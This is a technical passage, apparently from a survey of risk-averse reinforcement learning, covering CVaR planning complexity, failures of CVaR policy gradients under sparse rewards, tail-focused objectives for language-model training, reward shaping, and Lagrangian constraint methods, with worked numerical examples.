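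### Rewards that arrive only at the end

If every reward before the last step is zero, the budget never changes during the episode, so the agent can leave it out of the state. For each b, the agent can then solve an ordinary planning problem whose final reward is −(b − X)⁺.

It also does not need to try every b. For a fixed policy, b − E[(b − X)⁺]/α is a chain of straight lines that bends only where b equals a possible return, so the maximum occurs at one of those returns. A task with n possible final rewards therefore takes n ordinary planning problems. The original choice of routes has three possible returns. At α = 0.001 the three problems give these values:

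| b | Short route | Long route | Better route for this b |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1,000 | −1,000 | −1,000 | equal |
| 9 | −91.9 | 9 | long |
| 10 | −91 | −990 | short |

The largest value is 9, so the agent takes the long route.

Planning is even simpler when the final reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If a policy fails with probability p, its CVaR is 1 − p/α, or 0 if p exceeds α. The policy with the lowest p maximises both CVaR and the average return, so a risk-averse agent needs no special algorithm. Risk aversion can change which policy is best only when there are at least three possible returns, such as a fast trip, a slow trip and a catastrophe.

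*Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* proves that planning takes polynomial time even if the episode has no fixed length and ends only when the agent reaches one of several final states. Its method solves one linear program for each candidate VaR. The variables are the expected number of times the agent takes each action, the probability of each final state, and how much of that probability falls in the worst fraction α of outcomes. The main constraint requires the agent to leave each state as often as it enters it, unless it ends there.

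The same paper covers long-run average reward. A process that never ends eventually settles in a group of states that it never leaves. Each group has a fixed best average reward, so choosing a group is like choosing a final reward.

Sparse rewards can make planning easier but learning harder. A planner is given a model that specifies where the final rewards are and how likely each action is to lead to them, whereas a learner has to reach those rewards before it can use them.

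### Problems that are provably hard

Mannor and Tsitsiklis proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether any policy has an average return of at least λ and a variance of at most v. Their proof starts from the problem of deciding whether a list of positive integers can be split into two groups with equal sums. For example, the list 3, 5, 8 can be split this way because 3 + 5 = 8.

The list can be turned into a decision process in which half of the episodes end immediately with a return of 0. In the other half, the agent visits one state for each number and chooses to gain or lose that amount. The variance is zero only if every episode returns 0, which requires the gains and losses to cancel, as in 3 + 5 − 8. A fast method for the variance problem would therefore also be a fast method for this puzzle, which is NP-hard.

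This proof relies on large numbers. For small integer rewards, Mannor and Tsitsiklis give a pseudopolynomial algorithm that finds the lowest variance for a given average return. Restricting the policy to depend only on the current state and time makes the problem harder, and it is then NP-hard even when every reward is −1, 0 or 1. In the proof for this restricted case, the agent gains or loses 1 and then has to cancel this in a later state without remembering which happened.

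Exact VaR and static CVaR of a long sum of rewards are also hard to compute, even for a fixed policy. *Quantile Markov Decision Processes* (Li, Zhong and Brandeau, 2017) cites a proof that computing the distribution of a sum of independent random variables is NP-hard. To see why VaR is hard to compute, suppose an episode consists of n fair coin tosses, where heads on toss i gives reward rᵢ and tails gives nothing. All 2ⁿ sequences are equally likely, so VaR at α = k/2ⁿ is the k-th smallest total. With a fast method for VaR, a binary search over k could therefore determine in about n steps whether any set of these rewards adds up to a given number, which is another NP-hard problem.

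A fast method for computing CVaR would solve the same problem. At tail level α = k/2ⁿ, α times CVaR is the sum of the k smallest totals, divided by 2ⁿ. Subtracting the same quantity for k − 1 and multiplying by 2ⁿ therefore gives the k-th smallest total. This hardness result does not contradict the polynomial algorithms for tasks with only a final reward, because those tasks don't add up many rewards.

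*Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* calls VaR optimisation NP-hard, but the 2007 proof it cites is about choosing an investment portfolio, not planning in a decision process. Li and colleagues give an exact algorithm for decision processes. If rewards are integers of size at most R, its running time grows as AST × max(RT, S), where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. For other rewards, the running time can grow exponentially with T.

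Finding a policy that meets CVaR requirements on several kinds of reward, such as speed and energy use, is NP-hard. Suppose one action always gives 5, and another gives 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. At α = 0.2 both have a CVaR of 5, but choosing between them with a fair coin gives 3.75. If CVaR must be at least 5, the agent therefore has to pick one action without randomizing. *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* uses such choices to represent the true-or-false variables of a logical formula, and sets a CVaR requirement for each variable and each clause. The agent can meet all of these requirements only if some assignment makes the formula true, and deciding whether such an assignment exists is NP-hard.

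| Goal | Rewards | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Average at least λ, variance at most v | total over T steps | NP-hard |
| The same, policy sees only state and time | total over T steps | NP-hard even with rewards of −1, 0 and 1 |
| Limits on average, VaR and CVaR, one kind of reward | final reward or long-run average | polynomial |
| Limits on CVaR, several kinds of reward | final reward | NP-hard, but polynomial if the number of kinds is fixed |
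| Limits on CVaR, several kinds of reward | long-run average | NP-hard |
| Limits on VaR, several kinds of reward | long-run average | exponential algorithm, NP-hardness unknown in 2018 |

### A popular method that gave wrong answers

Chow and colleagues, whose 2015 paper linked CVaR to protection against a wrong model, also proposed a planning method that keeps track of the tail level instead of the budget. The tail level always lies between 0 and 1, whatever the rewards are, so it is easier to put on a grid. The method starts from a correct formula for a fixed policy:

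CVaR at α = min over ξ of Σ P(s′) ξ(s′) × (CVaR at level αξ(s′) from s′).

An adversary multiplies the probability of each next state s′ by a factor ξ(s′). Each factor is at most 1/α, and the resulting probabilities must add up to 1. In the delivery example with the short route, the adversary makes arrival at the fork so unlikely that the tail level there drops from 0.2 to 0.0001. At that level, the long route is better.

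To find the best policy, Chow and colleagues let the agent choose its action inside the minimisation, after the adversary has chosen the factors. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) showed that this can give the wrong answer, however fine the grid.

Their counterexample has two equally likely starting states and α = 0.5. The second state always gives 10. In the first state the agent can take a certain 0 or a gamble that gives 100 with probability 0.6 and −50 with probability 0.4. The safe action has a CVaR of 0 over all episodes. The gamble has a CVaR of −14, because the worst half consists of the 20% of episodes that return −50 and another 30% that return 10. The best possible CVaR is therefore 0, but the method calculates 4.

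The method gives 4 because it lets the agent respond to the adversary. If the adversary gives the first state a probability of 1, the agent gambles and averages 40. If the adversary lowers that probability to 0.4, the agent plays safe and gets 6. The adversary does best with 0.6, which limits the agent to 4. A real agent must commit to one action, and the adversary can then choose the worst factors for that action. The two actions also tie at 0.6, so the method may return the gamble, whose true CVaR is −14.

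According to Hau and colleagues, several later papers relied on the faulty method, including one on motion planning for automated vehicles. They suggest that the error went unnoticed because the formula works for evaluating a fixed policy. The error does not affect the budget method. A similar decomposition is correct for VaR because its factors are chosen to maximise the result, and the order of two maximisations does not matter.

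Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, proved that the value calculated for a policy is never below its true CVaR, so any error makes the policy look safer than it is. They also showed that no algorithm can always achieve the original aim of finding one policy, based on the state and tail level, that is best for every starting α. In their example, starting levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all lead to the same state with a tail level of 0.5, but each requires a different action there.

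The agent uses α only to choose the starting b, so W does not depend on α and one table of W covers every tail level. Muni and colleagues point this out for their version of the budget method, but Godbout and Durand describe the method as restricted to a single starting α.

### Measures that keep the Bellman equation

Iterated CVaR has its own Bellman equation, so it needs no budget. At each step the agent sorts the values of the possible next states and averages the worst fraction α, which takes polynomial time. *Risk-Averse Dynamic Programming for Markov Decision Processes* (Ruszczyński, 2010) derives such equations for a broad class of risk measures, in both finite-horizon and discounted infinite-horizon problems.

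In exchange, the agent gives up control over the tail of the total return. Muni and colleagues write that the resulting policies are often too cautious. The policies can also be too bold, as in the delivery example at α = 0.2, where iterated CVaR favours the short route at the fork. One step earlier, the cancelled trips make up the worst fifth of outcomes, so the second application of CVaR discards the fork, including the catastrophe, and gives a value of 0 whatever happens there. The agent therefore takes the short route, which has a static CVaR of −0.25.

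The entropic measure stays consistent without any change to its meaning. It depends on the average of exp(−βX), and the exponential of a sum is a product:

exp(−β(r + X′)) = exp(−βr) × exp(−βX′),

where X′ is the return still to come. Past rewards multiply every option by the same factor, so they cannot change which option is best. The Bellman equation becomes

V(s) = max over a of ( r − (1/β) log E[exp(−βV(s′))] ).

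In the delivery example, cancelled trips add the same amount to the average of exp(−βX) whichever route the agent plans to take. For any given β, the agent therefore prefers the same route before departure as it does at the fork.

The budget method also works for other optimized certainty equivalents, though exponential utility is one of the few cases that do not need it. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) surveys this family.

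The entropic measure's parameter β is hard to choose, and the measure cannot make the agent's caution depend on how much it has already earned, so it cannot express a goal such as avoiding a total below zero. Discounting multiplies a return that starts one step later by γ, which has the same effect as lowering β to γβ. The agent therefore becomes less cautious as the episode goes on, and its best action depends on the time as well as the state.

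## How sparse rewards stall exploration and policy gradients

A learner can take millions of episodes to find a sparse reward. A risk-averse learner can then reach the reward many times without learning from it, because the standard training method discards the episodes with the highest returns.

### Finding the first reward

Suppose an agent makes 20 choices between two actions, and only one of the 2²⁰ possible sequences earns a reward. An agent that chooses at random succeeds about once in a million episodes, and needs about 3.1 million episodes for a 95% chance of at least one success. Until the first success, every return is 0, so the agent can't learn which actions are better. The most common exploration method, ε-greedy, takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise the action with the highest estimated value. It doesn't help here because all the estimates are still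 0.

Directed exploration keeps track of what the agent has already tried. Suppose a wrong choice ends the episode at once, so the task has only 20 states, each with one wrong action. An agent that always heads for an untried action rules out one wrong action with every failure and succeeds within 21 episodes. Keeping track does not help in the tree used to prove the lower bound for terminal rewards, because every action sequence there leads to a different state.

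When outcomes are random, the agent has to try each action many times. Most directed exploration methods, including CVaR-UCBVI, then use an optimism bonus that typically shrinks as 1/√n after n tries.

### Optimism and risk aversion

Optimism tends to conflict with risk aversion. An optimistic agent tries a short route because it has no data on that route, whereas an agent that assumes the worst about anything unknown never tries it, so it never learns how safe the route is. An agent can combine the two by being optimistic about what it does not know and averse to the randomness it has measured.

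In *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative*, Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues (2019) built an algorithm on this idea. It learns the distribution of returns for each action and moves c/√n of the probability from the worst outcomes to the best possible return, where n is the number of times the action has been tried. It then picks the action whose altered distribution has the highest CVaR. With c = 1 and 100 tries, for example, the worst 10% of the recorded outcomes count as the best possible return. The shift shrinks as the agent gains experience, so its choices depend more on the measured risk.

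They tested it on a chain of 25 states in which the agent can replace a machine, which ends the episode, or keep it and move on. Replacement gets cheaper along the chain. In the last state, keeping the machine is cheaper on average than replacing it, but the cost of keeping it varies widely, so the best policy at α = 0.25 is to replace it there. An agent that acts at random reaches that state about once in 17 million episodes. The optimistic algorithm quickly found the best policy, and learned faster than ε-greedy exploration in simulated treatment of HIV and diabetes. In the diabetes simulator, the share of training episodes with dangerously high or low blood sugar fell from 11.2% to 4.2% for one patient, from 2.3% to 1.4% for a second and from 3.3% to 1.7% for a third. This was a side effect of learning faster, since the algorithm does nothing to avoid danger while it learns.

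Keramati and colleagues recommend the method for problems where outcomes are "undesirable but not catastrophic". The short route is an example of why. With c = 1, the shift hides all the catastrophes until c/√n falls below 0.0001. At α = 0.001, the agent would make about 100 million trips, with about 10,000 catastrophes, before it switched to the long route. With c = 0.1, it would still make about a million trips before switching.

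Ni, Liu and Lai (2024), in *Risk-Sensitive Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, avoid the conflict by having the agent explore before it receives any rewards. In the first phase the agent only learns where its actions lead. For each state and action it keeps an upper bound on its prediction error, which combines a term proportional to 1/√n with the bounds for the states that follow. It takes the action with the largest bound and stops exploring when the bound at the start of the episode falls below εα/3. The factor α offsets the division by α in the formula for CVaR. In the second phase the agent receives a reward function and plans with the remaining-budget method, without further trials. Data collected for one tail level can be reused for every higher level and any reward function.

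With S states, A actions and H steps, this takes at most about S²AH⁴/(α²ε²) episodes, and Ni and colleagues proved that any such method needs at least about S²AH²/(αε²). For the lower bound, they took a problem that is hard for an agent maximising the average and added a new starting state before it. This state leads to the old problem with probability α, and otherwise leads to a state that gives the highest reward at every step. The worst fraction α of episodes are then those spent in the old problem, which the agent reaches in only that fraction of its attempts.

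In a test on a 21 × 21 grid at α = 0.05, about 1,500 episodes of exploration were enough to reach a CVaR of 4.26, compared with 4.31 for a planner that knew the true probabilities. The upper bound, without its constants, gives about 5 × 10¹⁵ episodes for the same task, so it is of little use for estimating how many episodes an ordinary problem needs. The method is also risky in the real world, because an agent that does not yet know which states are dangerous has to visit them all.

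### The CVaR policy gradient

Many agents do not store a table of states. They use a neural network as the policy and adjust its parameters θ in the direction that raises the objective. Let ∇ be the gradient with respect to θ, and let

Z = Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

be the direction that makes the actions of an episode more likely, where π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy takes action aₜ in state sₜ. The gradient of a probability is the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, and the environment's own probabilities do not depend on θ. For the average return this gives

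∇E[X] = E[X Z].

The agent can estimate the right-hand side from a batch of episodes without knowing how the environment works.

For CVaR, the derivation starts from the formula b − E[(b − X)⁺]/α, whose maximum lies at b = q, the α-quantile of the return. At a smooth maximum, a small change in b has no effect on the value, so one can hold b at q and differentiate only the probabilities:

∇CVaR = −(1/α) ∇E[(q − X)⁺] = (1/α) E[ 1(X ≤ q) (X − q) Z ].

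The factor 1(X ≤ q) is 1 for episodes in the tail and 0 for all others. In practice, the agent estimates q from the batch of N episodes and averages the expression over them.

The first defect is that the agent discards most of its data. At α = 0.05, it uses only 20 episodes from a batch of 400 in the update. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* proves that if the agent could sample directly from the tail and reweight the results, the variance of the gradient would be at most α times as large.

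The second defect is that the gradient vanishes when all the returns in the tail are equal, because X − q is then zero for each of them. This happened to the agent that tossed a coin between the two routes.

Sparse rewards make this the normal case. If an episode returns 1 for success and 0 for failure, then q is 0 and every difference is zero whenever at least a fraction α of the batch fails. At α = 0.05, the agent can therefore learn only from batches in which more than 95% of episodes succeed. The true CVaR is also 0 for every policy that fails with probability α or more, so the objective is flat where an untrained agent starts, and a better estimator would not solve the problem.

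### Blindness to success

The same paper introduced the Guarded Maze, where rewards are a little richer. The agent earns 16 points for reaching a target and loses one point per step, up to 32. The shortest path crosses a zone where a guard is present in 20% of episodes and imposes a random penalty, exponentially distributed with a mean of 32. A longer path avoids the zone.

Crossing reduces the return by only 6.4 points on average, so the short path has a higher average return than the long path. In the worst 5% of episodes the loss averages 76 points, so the short path's CVaR at α = 0.05 is below −60, which is worse than the −32 from wandering around for the whole episode. The long path has the highest CVaR.

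The standard CVaR policy gradient never learned to take the long path. During training the agent took it in up to half of the episodes in a batch, but none of these episodes was among the worst 5%. In most batches the 20 worst episodes all returned −32 because they reached neither the guard nor the target, so the gradient was zero.

The paper calls the flat stretch a tail barrier. A policy has a β-tail barrier if the worst fraction β of its returns are all equal. At one point in the maze, β was 0.9. If β is greater than α, the agent is stuck unless a batch happens to contain so few of the flat returns that its α-quantile lies above them. The probability that this happens at least once in n updates with batches of N episodes is at most

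n × exp(−2N(β − α)²).

With α = 0.05, β = 0.25 and N = 400, about 100 episodes in each batch should have the flat return, and an escape requires fewer than 20. The exponential is about 10⁻¹⁴. A zero gradient leaves the policy unchanged, so the next batch comes from the same distribution as the last, and even over a million updates the chance of escape is below 1 in 10 million. Larger batches make escape less likely, since N is in the exponent.

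### Gradual risk aversion and harder conditions

The paper's remedy has two parts. The first, soft risk, starts training at a tail level of 1, where the agent learns from every episode, and lowers it steadily to α over the first 80% of training. The second uses the cross-entropy method to make the environment harsher, for example by raising the guard's probability and payment, and corrects for this with importance weights. A fifth of the episodes come from the original conditions, in case changes in the policy make other conditions the dangerous ones.

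Neither soft risk nor harsher conditions worked alone in the maze. With only soft risk, the agent learned the short path while it was still indifferent to risk and stayed with it. With only harsher conditions, it still failed to learn from successful episodes. With both, it learned from successful episodes, evaluated them under harsh conditions, and learned the long path.

In a driving game, the agent had to follow an erratic car closely without hitting it. At α = 0.01, the combined method lowered the CVaR of the cost by 28% compared with the other methods. The plain CVaR policy gradient had a worse CVaR than an agent that ignored risk. In a third task, allocating servers to user requests, the plain CVaR policy gradient kept risk low by running eight servers at all times, while the combined method ran five and added more when demand peaked.

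The dangers in these tests were not very rare. The guard appeared in one episode in five, and the leading car braked hard in about 4% of episodes (a probability of 0.002 at each of 20 decisions). The method also requires a developer who can control the conditions and has guessed which ones matter.

### Repairs that use every episode

Later methods do without control of the environment. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*, observed that a driver on an empty road has no need to be cautious, and that many tasks call for risk aversion in only a few states. Their policy is a mixture,

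π = w π′ + (1 − w) π₀,

where π₀ maximises the average return, π′ handles the risky states, and the weight w depends on the state. The agent trains π₀ on all its episodes and trains π′ and w with the CVaR policy gradient. Because π₀ earns rewards early, it lifts the tail off the flat stretch.

In a small maze with a similar choice of paths, the mixture learned the risk-averse path and the plain gradient learned nothing useful, although Luo and colleagues gave the mixture a ready-made π₀. In two simulated walking tasks where one direction brought noisy rewards, the robot stayed near its starting point when trained with the plain gradient but walked in the other direction when trained with the mixture. The method depends on the two kinds of behaviour being the same in most states.

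*Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) keeps every episode but lowers any return X above a cap C to C, and maximises the average of min(X, C). If C is the VaR of the policy with the best CVaR, maximising this average finds that policy. This follows from the formula with b, because −E[(b − X)⁺] equals E[min(X, b)] − b, and the last term is constant when b is fixed. The right cap isn't known beforehand, so the algorithm moves C towards the current policy's VaR after each batch. It also keeps C slightly above the CVaR of a policy that does nothing, so that successes and failures still have different capped returns.

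They made the Guarded Maze harder by charging for every step instead of only the first 32. Each method had six training runs, and CVaR-PPO is a version of the CVaR policy gradient built on PPO, a popular algorithm that limits the size of each update:

| Method | Learned the long path | Learned the short path | Never reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR policy gradient | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| CVaR-PPO | 2 | 1 | 3 |
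| Return capping | 6 | 0 | 0 |

In a grid version of the maze, CVaR-PPO always found the long path but needed about twice as many steps as return capping. Return capping's results depended heavily on the minimum cap. Setting it to the theoretically correct value made the agents settle for the short path, probably because that path is simpler to learn and is rewarded immediately when the cap is high. In a moon-landing task, a suitable minimum came from first training an agent that ignored risk, which took 400,000 steps.

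In the running example, return capping does not help an agent on the short route. At α = 0.001 the right cap is 9, so in a batch without a catastrophe every capped return is 9 on both routes, and the agent has no basis for choosing between them. If the agent already takes the short route almost every time, its VaR is 10 and the cap rises to 10. The short route's capped average is then 9.899, which beats 9, so the agent stays there. Return capping lets the agent learn from successes that would otherwise be discarded, but only the catastrophes provide evidence against the short route.

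Luo and Delage use the fact that CVaR is the average of VaR over all levels from 0 to α. VaR has a version of the Bellman equation, so a method that optimizes it can learn from every step of every episode. Their method adds a VaR gradient to the usual CVaR gradient, with the VaR level drawn at random from the tail. They compared it with the alternatives over ten runs per task, using batches of only 20 episodes. In the small maze at α = 0.1, return capping reached high returns but did not take the long path in every run, while the new method converged on it quickly. In the moon-landing task at α = 0.2, only the new method learned to land almost always on the side without noisy rewards. The VaR part of the method has not been proven to converge from an arbitrary starting point.

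*CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping* (November 2026) still counts blindness to success among the field's structural problems. It proposes a fix for tasks in which the agent only decides when to stop. A soft penalty at every step lets the rewards at other stopping times contribute to the gradient, even when the episode's own return lies above the quantile.

### Pass-or-fail training of language models

Language models trained on pass-or-fail rewards have a similar problem, although their developers usually maximise the average. A widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), generates a group of G answers to the same prompt and scores each against the group's mean. If all the scores are equal, every difference is zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives the probability of this as

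(1 − p)^G + p^G,

where p is the chance that one answer succeeds. With G = 16 and p = 0.01, about 85% of groups teach the model nothing, and at p = 0.001 about 98% do. The condition is milder than for the CVaR gradient, because a single success in a group is enough. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found that a model's performance across training checkpoints fell as the share of problems with no correct answer rose, with a correlation of −0.86. This does not establish the cause, since a weaker model also fails more problems.

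The reward gradient can also vanish in safety training. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out that a group of answers produces no reward gradient if they are all unsafe or all safe. For a model that gives one unsafe answer in 10,000, about 99.8% of groups of 16 contain only safe answers.

Developers can filter out such groups and draw new prompts, or start with easier problems, as the curriculum paper recommends. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) replaces the group mean with a fixed threshold, so a correct answer always counts +1 and a wrong one −1. An all-failed group then pushes the model away from all its answers. The paper proves that on average this raises the chance of at least one success among G answers. But the average push is proportional to ∇p, which equals p times the average of Z over successful answers. When successes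 are extremely rare, this push is tiny compared with the noise from the failed answers, so the update carries almost no information about which answers would succeed.

### Seeking rare successes

Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, change how much a rare success counts. For rewards between 0 and 1, the average reward equals the area under the curve P(reward > t) as t runs from 0 to 1. Their method, TailRL, takes the logarithm first and maximises

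∫₀¹ log P(reward > t) dt.

If P is the probability that the model reaches a given reward level, the gradient of log P is ∇P/P. A level that the model reaches once in 100 attempts therefore gets 100 times the weight it has in the gradient of the average reward. For pass-or-fail rewards, the objective becomes log p, where p is the probability of passing.

Each reward level has one unit of credit, which the answers that exceed it share equally. Suppose four answers score 0, 0.2, 0.2 and 1. The top three share the 0.2 of credit for levels up to 0.2, so they get 0.067 each. Only the best answer exceeds the levels from 0.2 to 1, so it gets another 0.8, or 0.867 in total. It therefore gets 13 times as much credit as each middle answer for a score five times as high. Before the update, the method subtracts the group's average credit from each answer's credit, so a group with equal scores still produces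 no gradient.

The benefit was largest where successes were possible but rare. Using mazes written as text, Ramasubramanian and colleagues started with models that found a shortest path in 0.01% to 1% of attempts. At the low end of this range, TailRL learned reliably, but GRPO and RLOO, a related method, did not. With 16 attempts per maze and a success rate of 0.01%, only about one group of attempts in 625 contains a shortest path, so the model also relied on partial credit for ending near the goal.

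In another test, a model with 1.7 billion parameters rewrote C++ programs to make them faster. A wrong program scored 0 and a correct one scored its speed-up, so copying the input scored 1. At the start, 74.4% of the rewrites were wrong, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and 2.1% were correct and faster. Models trained with GRPO and RLOO soon learned to copy the input. More than 98% of their programs were correct, but the best of 1,024 attempts was on average no faster than the original. With TailRL, the best attempt was 7.7 times as fast and the mean reward during training rose to 2.92, but fewer of the programs were correct.

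### The upper tail and the lower tail

The objective caused the drop in correctness. If a policy avoids failure 99.99% of the time, the logarithm gives the remaining failures a weight of 1/0.9999, which is practically the same weight they have in the average. TailRL therefore adds no aversion to rare catastrophes, and can lead to a policy that causes more of them.

With returns rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, a policy that always takes the long route scores minus infinity because it never reaches the top level. The best policy always takes the short route. If the catastrophe returned −20,000 instead of −1,000, the short route would average 8.0, well below 9, but TailRL would still take it on about half of all trips.

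TailRL is relevant to blindness to success because it keeps rare good episodes in the training signal, and these may at first include episodes that follow a safe strategy. It would not lead the agent to choose the safe strategy in the Guarded Maze, however, because the short path earns more in the 80% of episodes without a guard. One could also minimise the log of the failure probability p, which would weight each observed failure by 1/p. That would make better use of the failures in a batch, but a batch without failures would still provide no signal about them.

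### Reward shaping

The obvious response to sparse rewards is reward shaping, which gives the agent extra rewards for intermediate progress, such as getting closer to a target, so that it can start learning before its first success.

Some forms of shaping leave the best policy unchanged. Let Φ(s) be a score for the progress made in state s, and suppose the agent receives an extra reward of Φ(s′) − Φ(s) for each step from s to s′. Over an undiscounted episode, these extra rewards add up to Φ at the end minus Φ at the start. If all episodes start in the same state and Φ is the same in every final state, every return changes by the same constant. The CVaR of every policy also changes by that constant, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

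This harmless kind of shaping cannot fix a vanishing CVaR gradient, because the gradient depends only on each episode's total return. Failed episodes that had equal returns before shaping still have equal returns after it. Unlike the plain CVaR policy gradient, methods that learn a value for each state can use the intermediate rewards. Spreading the objective over the steps has a similar limit. Muni and colleagues and return capping use the same formula for per-step rewards, and it gives zero until the original task gives a nonzero reward.

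Breaking the tie requires rewards that change the totals, and these can change which policy is best. The partial credit in the text mazes broke the tie usefully. In the programming task, the reward of 1 for a program that was correct but no faster was also a kind of partial credit, and two of the three methods got no further than that reward.

Small details of the reward can have the same effect on risk. The original Guarded Maze limits step penalties to 32 points in total, which gives wandering a better CVaR than the short path. Mead and colleagues removed the limit. An episode can last 161 steps, so wandering then returns about −161 and the short path becomes better. The long path is best either way, but without the limit, an agent that has not found it has a reason to cross the guarded zone.

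Developers also use shaping to discourage risky behaviour directly. Mead and colleagues object that this makes it hard to say how risk-averse the agent has become. Suppose a developer subtracts 1 point whenever an agent that maximises average reward takes the short route. The short route now averages 9 − 1,010p, so the agent takes the long route for any p above zero, even one in a billion. An agent that maximises CVaR at α = 0.05, with no penalty, would switch to the short route once p fell below about 1 in 20,000. If the penalty were half a point, the first agent would take the short route at the true probability of 1 in 10,000, while the CVaR agent would still take the long route.

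## Setting the trade-off between reward and risk

Before training a risk-averse agent, a developer has to decide how much reward to give up for safety. Every method has a setting for this, and the best value usually depends on how often failures happen, which the developer doesn't know. A developer who tries several values still has to measure the failure rate of each resulting policy.

### The settings and the failure rate

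Besides the tail level α and the entropic parameter β, developers commonly use one of these:

- a penalty λ, which the agent loses for each failure
- a weight w between 0 and 1, with which the agent maximises (1 − w) × average return + w × CVaR
- a limit d on the failure rate

Suppose that a failed trip on the short route earns nothing and costs the agent a penalty λ, instead of returning −1,000. The short route's average return is then 10(1 − p) − λp. This equals 9, the return of the long route, when

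λ = 1/p − 10.

The table gives this penalty for three values of p. It also gives the values of α, β and w at which the agent's choice flips, calculated with the original return of −1,000.

| Setting | p = 1 in 1,000 | p = 1 in 10,000 | p = 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty λ | 990 | 9,990 | 99,990 |
| Tail level α | long route at every α | 0.101 | 0.0101 |
| Entropic β | long route at every β | 0.0036 | 0.0064 |
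| Weight w on CVaR at α = 0.001 | long route at every w | 0.009 | 0.098 |
| Limit d | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |

A developer who believes p is 1 in 1,000 might set the penalty at 2,000 to keep the agent on the long route. If p is really 1 in 10,000, the agent takes the short route. The entropic β changes least between the last two columns, because a small increase in β adds a lot of weight to the worst returns.

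### Constraints and multipliers

Constrained reinforcement learning lets the developer state the limit directly. The agent maximises its average return E[X] while keeping its average cost E[C] at or below d, where C is 1 for a failed episode and 0 otherwise. The usual method turns the constraint into a penalty called a Lagrange multiplier. The agent maximises

E[X] − λ(E[C] − d),

and after each batch of episodes the algorithm updates the multiplier by

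λ ← max(0, λ + η(Ĉ − d)),

where Ĉ is the average cost in the batch and η is a step size. The penalty rises when the batch exceeds the limit and falls when it stays below. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned price of violating the constraint.

If p is 1 in 10,000 and the limit is 1 in 20,000, the best policy is to take the short route on half of all trips, because the constraint limits only the average failure rate. No fixed penalty reliably produces this policy. With a penalty below 9,990 the agent always takes the short route, with a penalty above 9,990 it always takes the long one, and at exactly 9,990 every mixture of the two is equally good.

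Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give an example with a similar jump, where the task is to minimise cos x while keeping sin x below a limit. Every fixed penalty leads to one end of the range or the other, but an adjustable multiplier found the right answer at every limit they tested, once they damped its updates. In the two-route example, the multiplier rises while the agent takes the short route and falls while it takes the long one, so the agent achieves the right mixture only on average over time. The algorithm in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) therefore returns a random mixture of all the policies it has produced.

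### How rare failures disturb the multiplier

Suppose the limit is 1 failure in 1,000 episodes, each batch has 1,000 episodes, and the policy's true failure rate is exactly at the limit. About 37% of batches contain no failures, which lowers the multiplier. Another 37% contain one failure, which leaves it unchanged. The remaining 26% contain two or more, which raises it. The multiplier should stay constant, but it moves up and down at random.

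A smaller step size η makes the multiplier fluctuate less but respond more slowly. In the example with a limit of 1 in 20,000, suppose the agent starts on the short route with a multiplier of 0. The multiplier has to reach 9,990 before the agent changes its behaviour. With batches of 1,000 trips and η = 200,000, the rise takes about a million trips and 100 catastrophes, and chance moves the multiplier by about 2,000 in that time. With η = 20,000, the random movement falls to about 630, but the rise takes 10 million trips and 1,000 catastrophes.

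If no policy can meet the limit, the multiplier keeps rising. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained controllers to keep a building within a comfortable temperature range. Some episodes began outside the range, so every policy violated the constraint. In all ten runs the multiplier reached its cap of 100, fifty times the largest hand-set weight. The resulting controllers used more energy than those trained with that weight.

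Ramirez and colleagues treat a multiplier that never stops growing as a useful sign that the constraint is impossible to satisfy. But the multiplier also keeps growing in the one-step example from *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, where a safe action exists but the agent's model was never trained on the unsafe event. In that case, the model needs to recognise costly events in the states the policy visits, and loosening the limit would only hide the fault.

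### Steadier multipliers

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) treats updating the multiplier as a control problem. The ordinary update adds up past violations, a form of integral control. It responds late, so the cost overshoots the limit and then oscillates around it. The paper adds a term proportional to the current violation and another for how fast the cost is changing. In simulated robot tasks, this damped the oscillations and greatly reduced violations during training.

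Later results for PID control are mixed. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between it and an ordinary multiplier, even after a lot of tuning. In one of the paper's tasks, a simulated car's average cost was lower with PID control (13.7 versus 16.7), but the 99th percentile was higher (83 versus 64). *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) compared safe learning methods on eight simulated robot tasks at three levels of difficulty. On the easiest level, PID control caused fewer violations during training than the ordinary multiplier wherever either method had any. At the end of training, however, the ordinary multiplier met the limit in 96% of all cases and PID control in 79%. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes a controller that includes both updates as special cases, and reports less oscillation in simulations.

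All these controllers address the delay between a violation and the response. Rare failures cause a different problem, because the measured violation is mostly noise. Reacting more strongly to the latest batch makes the controller more sensitive to that noise. Averaging over many batches reduces the noise but brings back the delay.

### Constraining an extreme quantile

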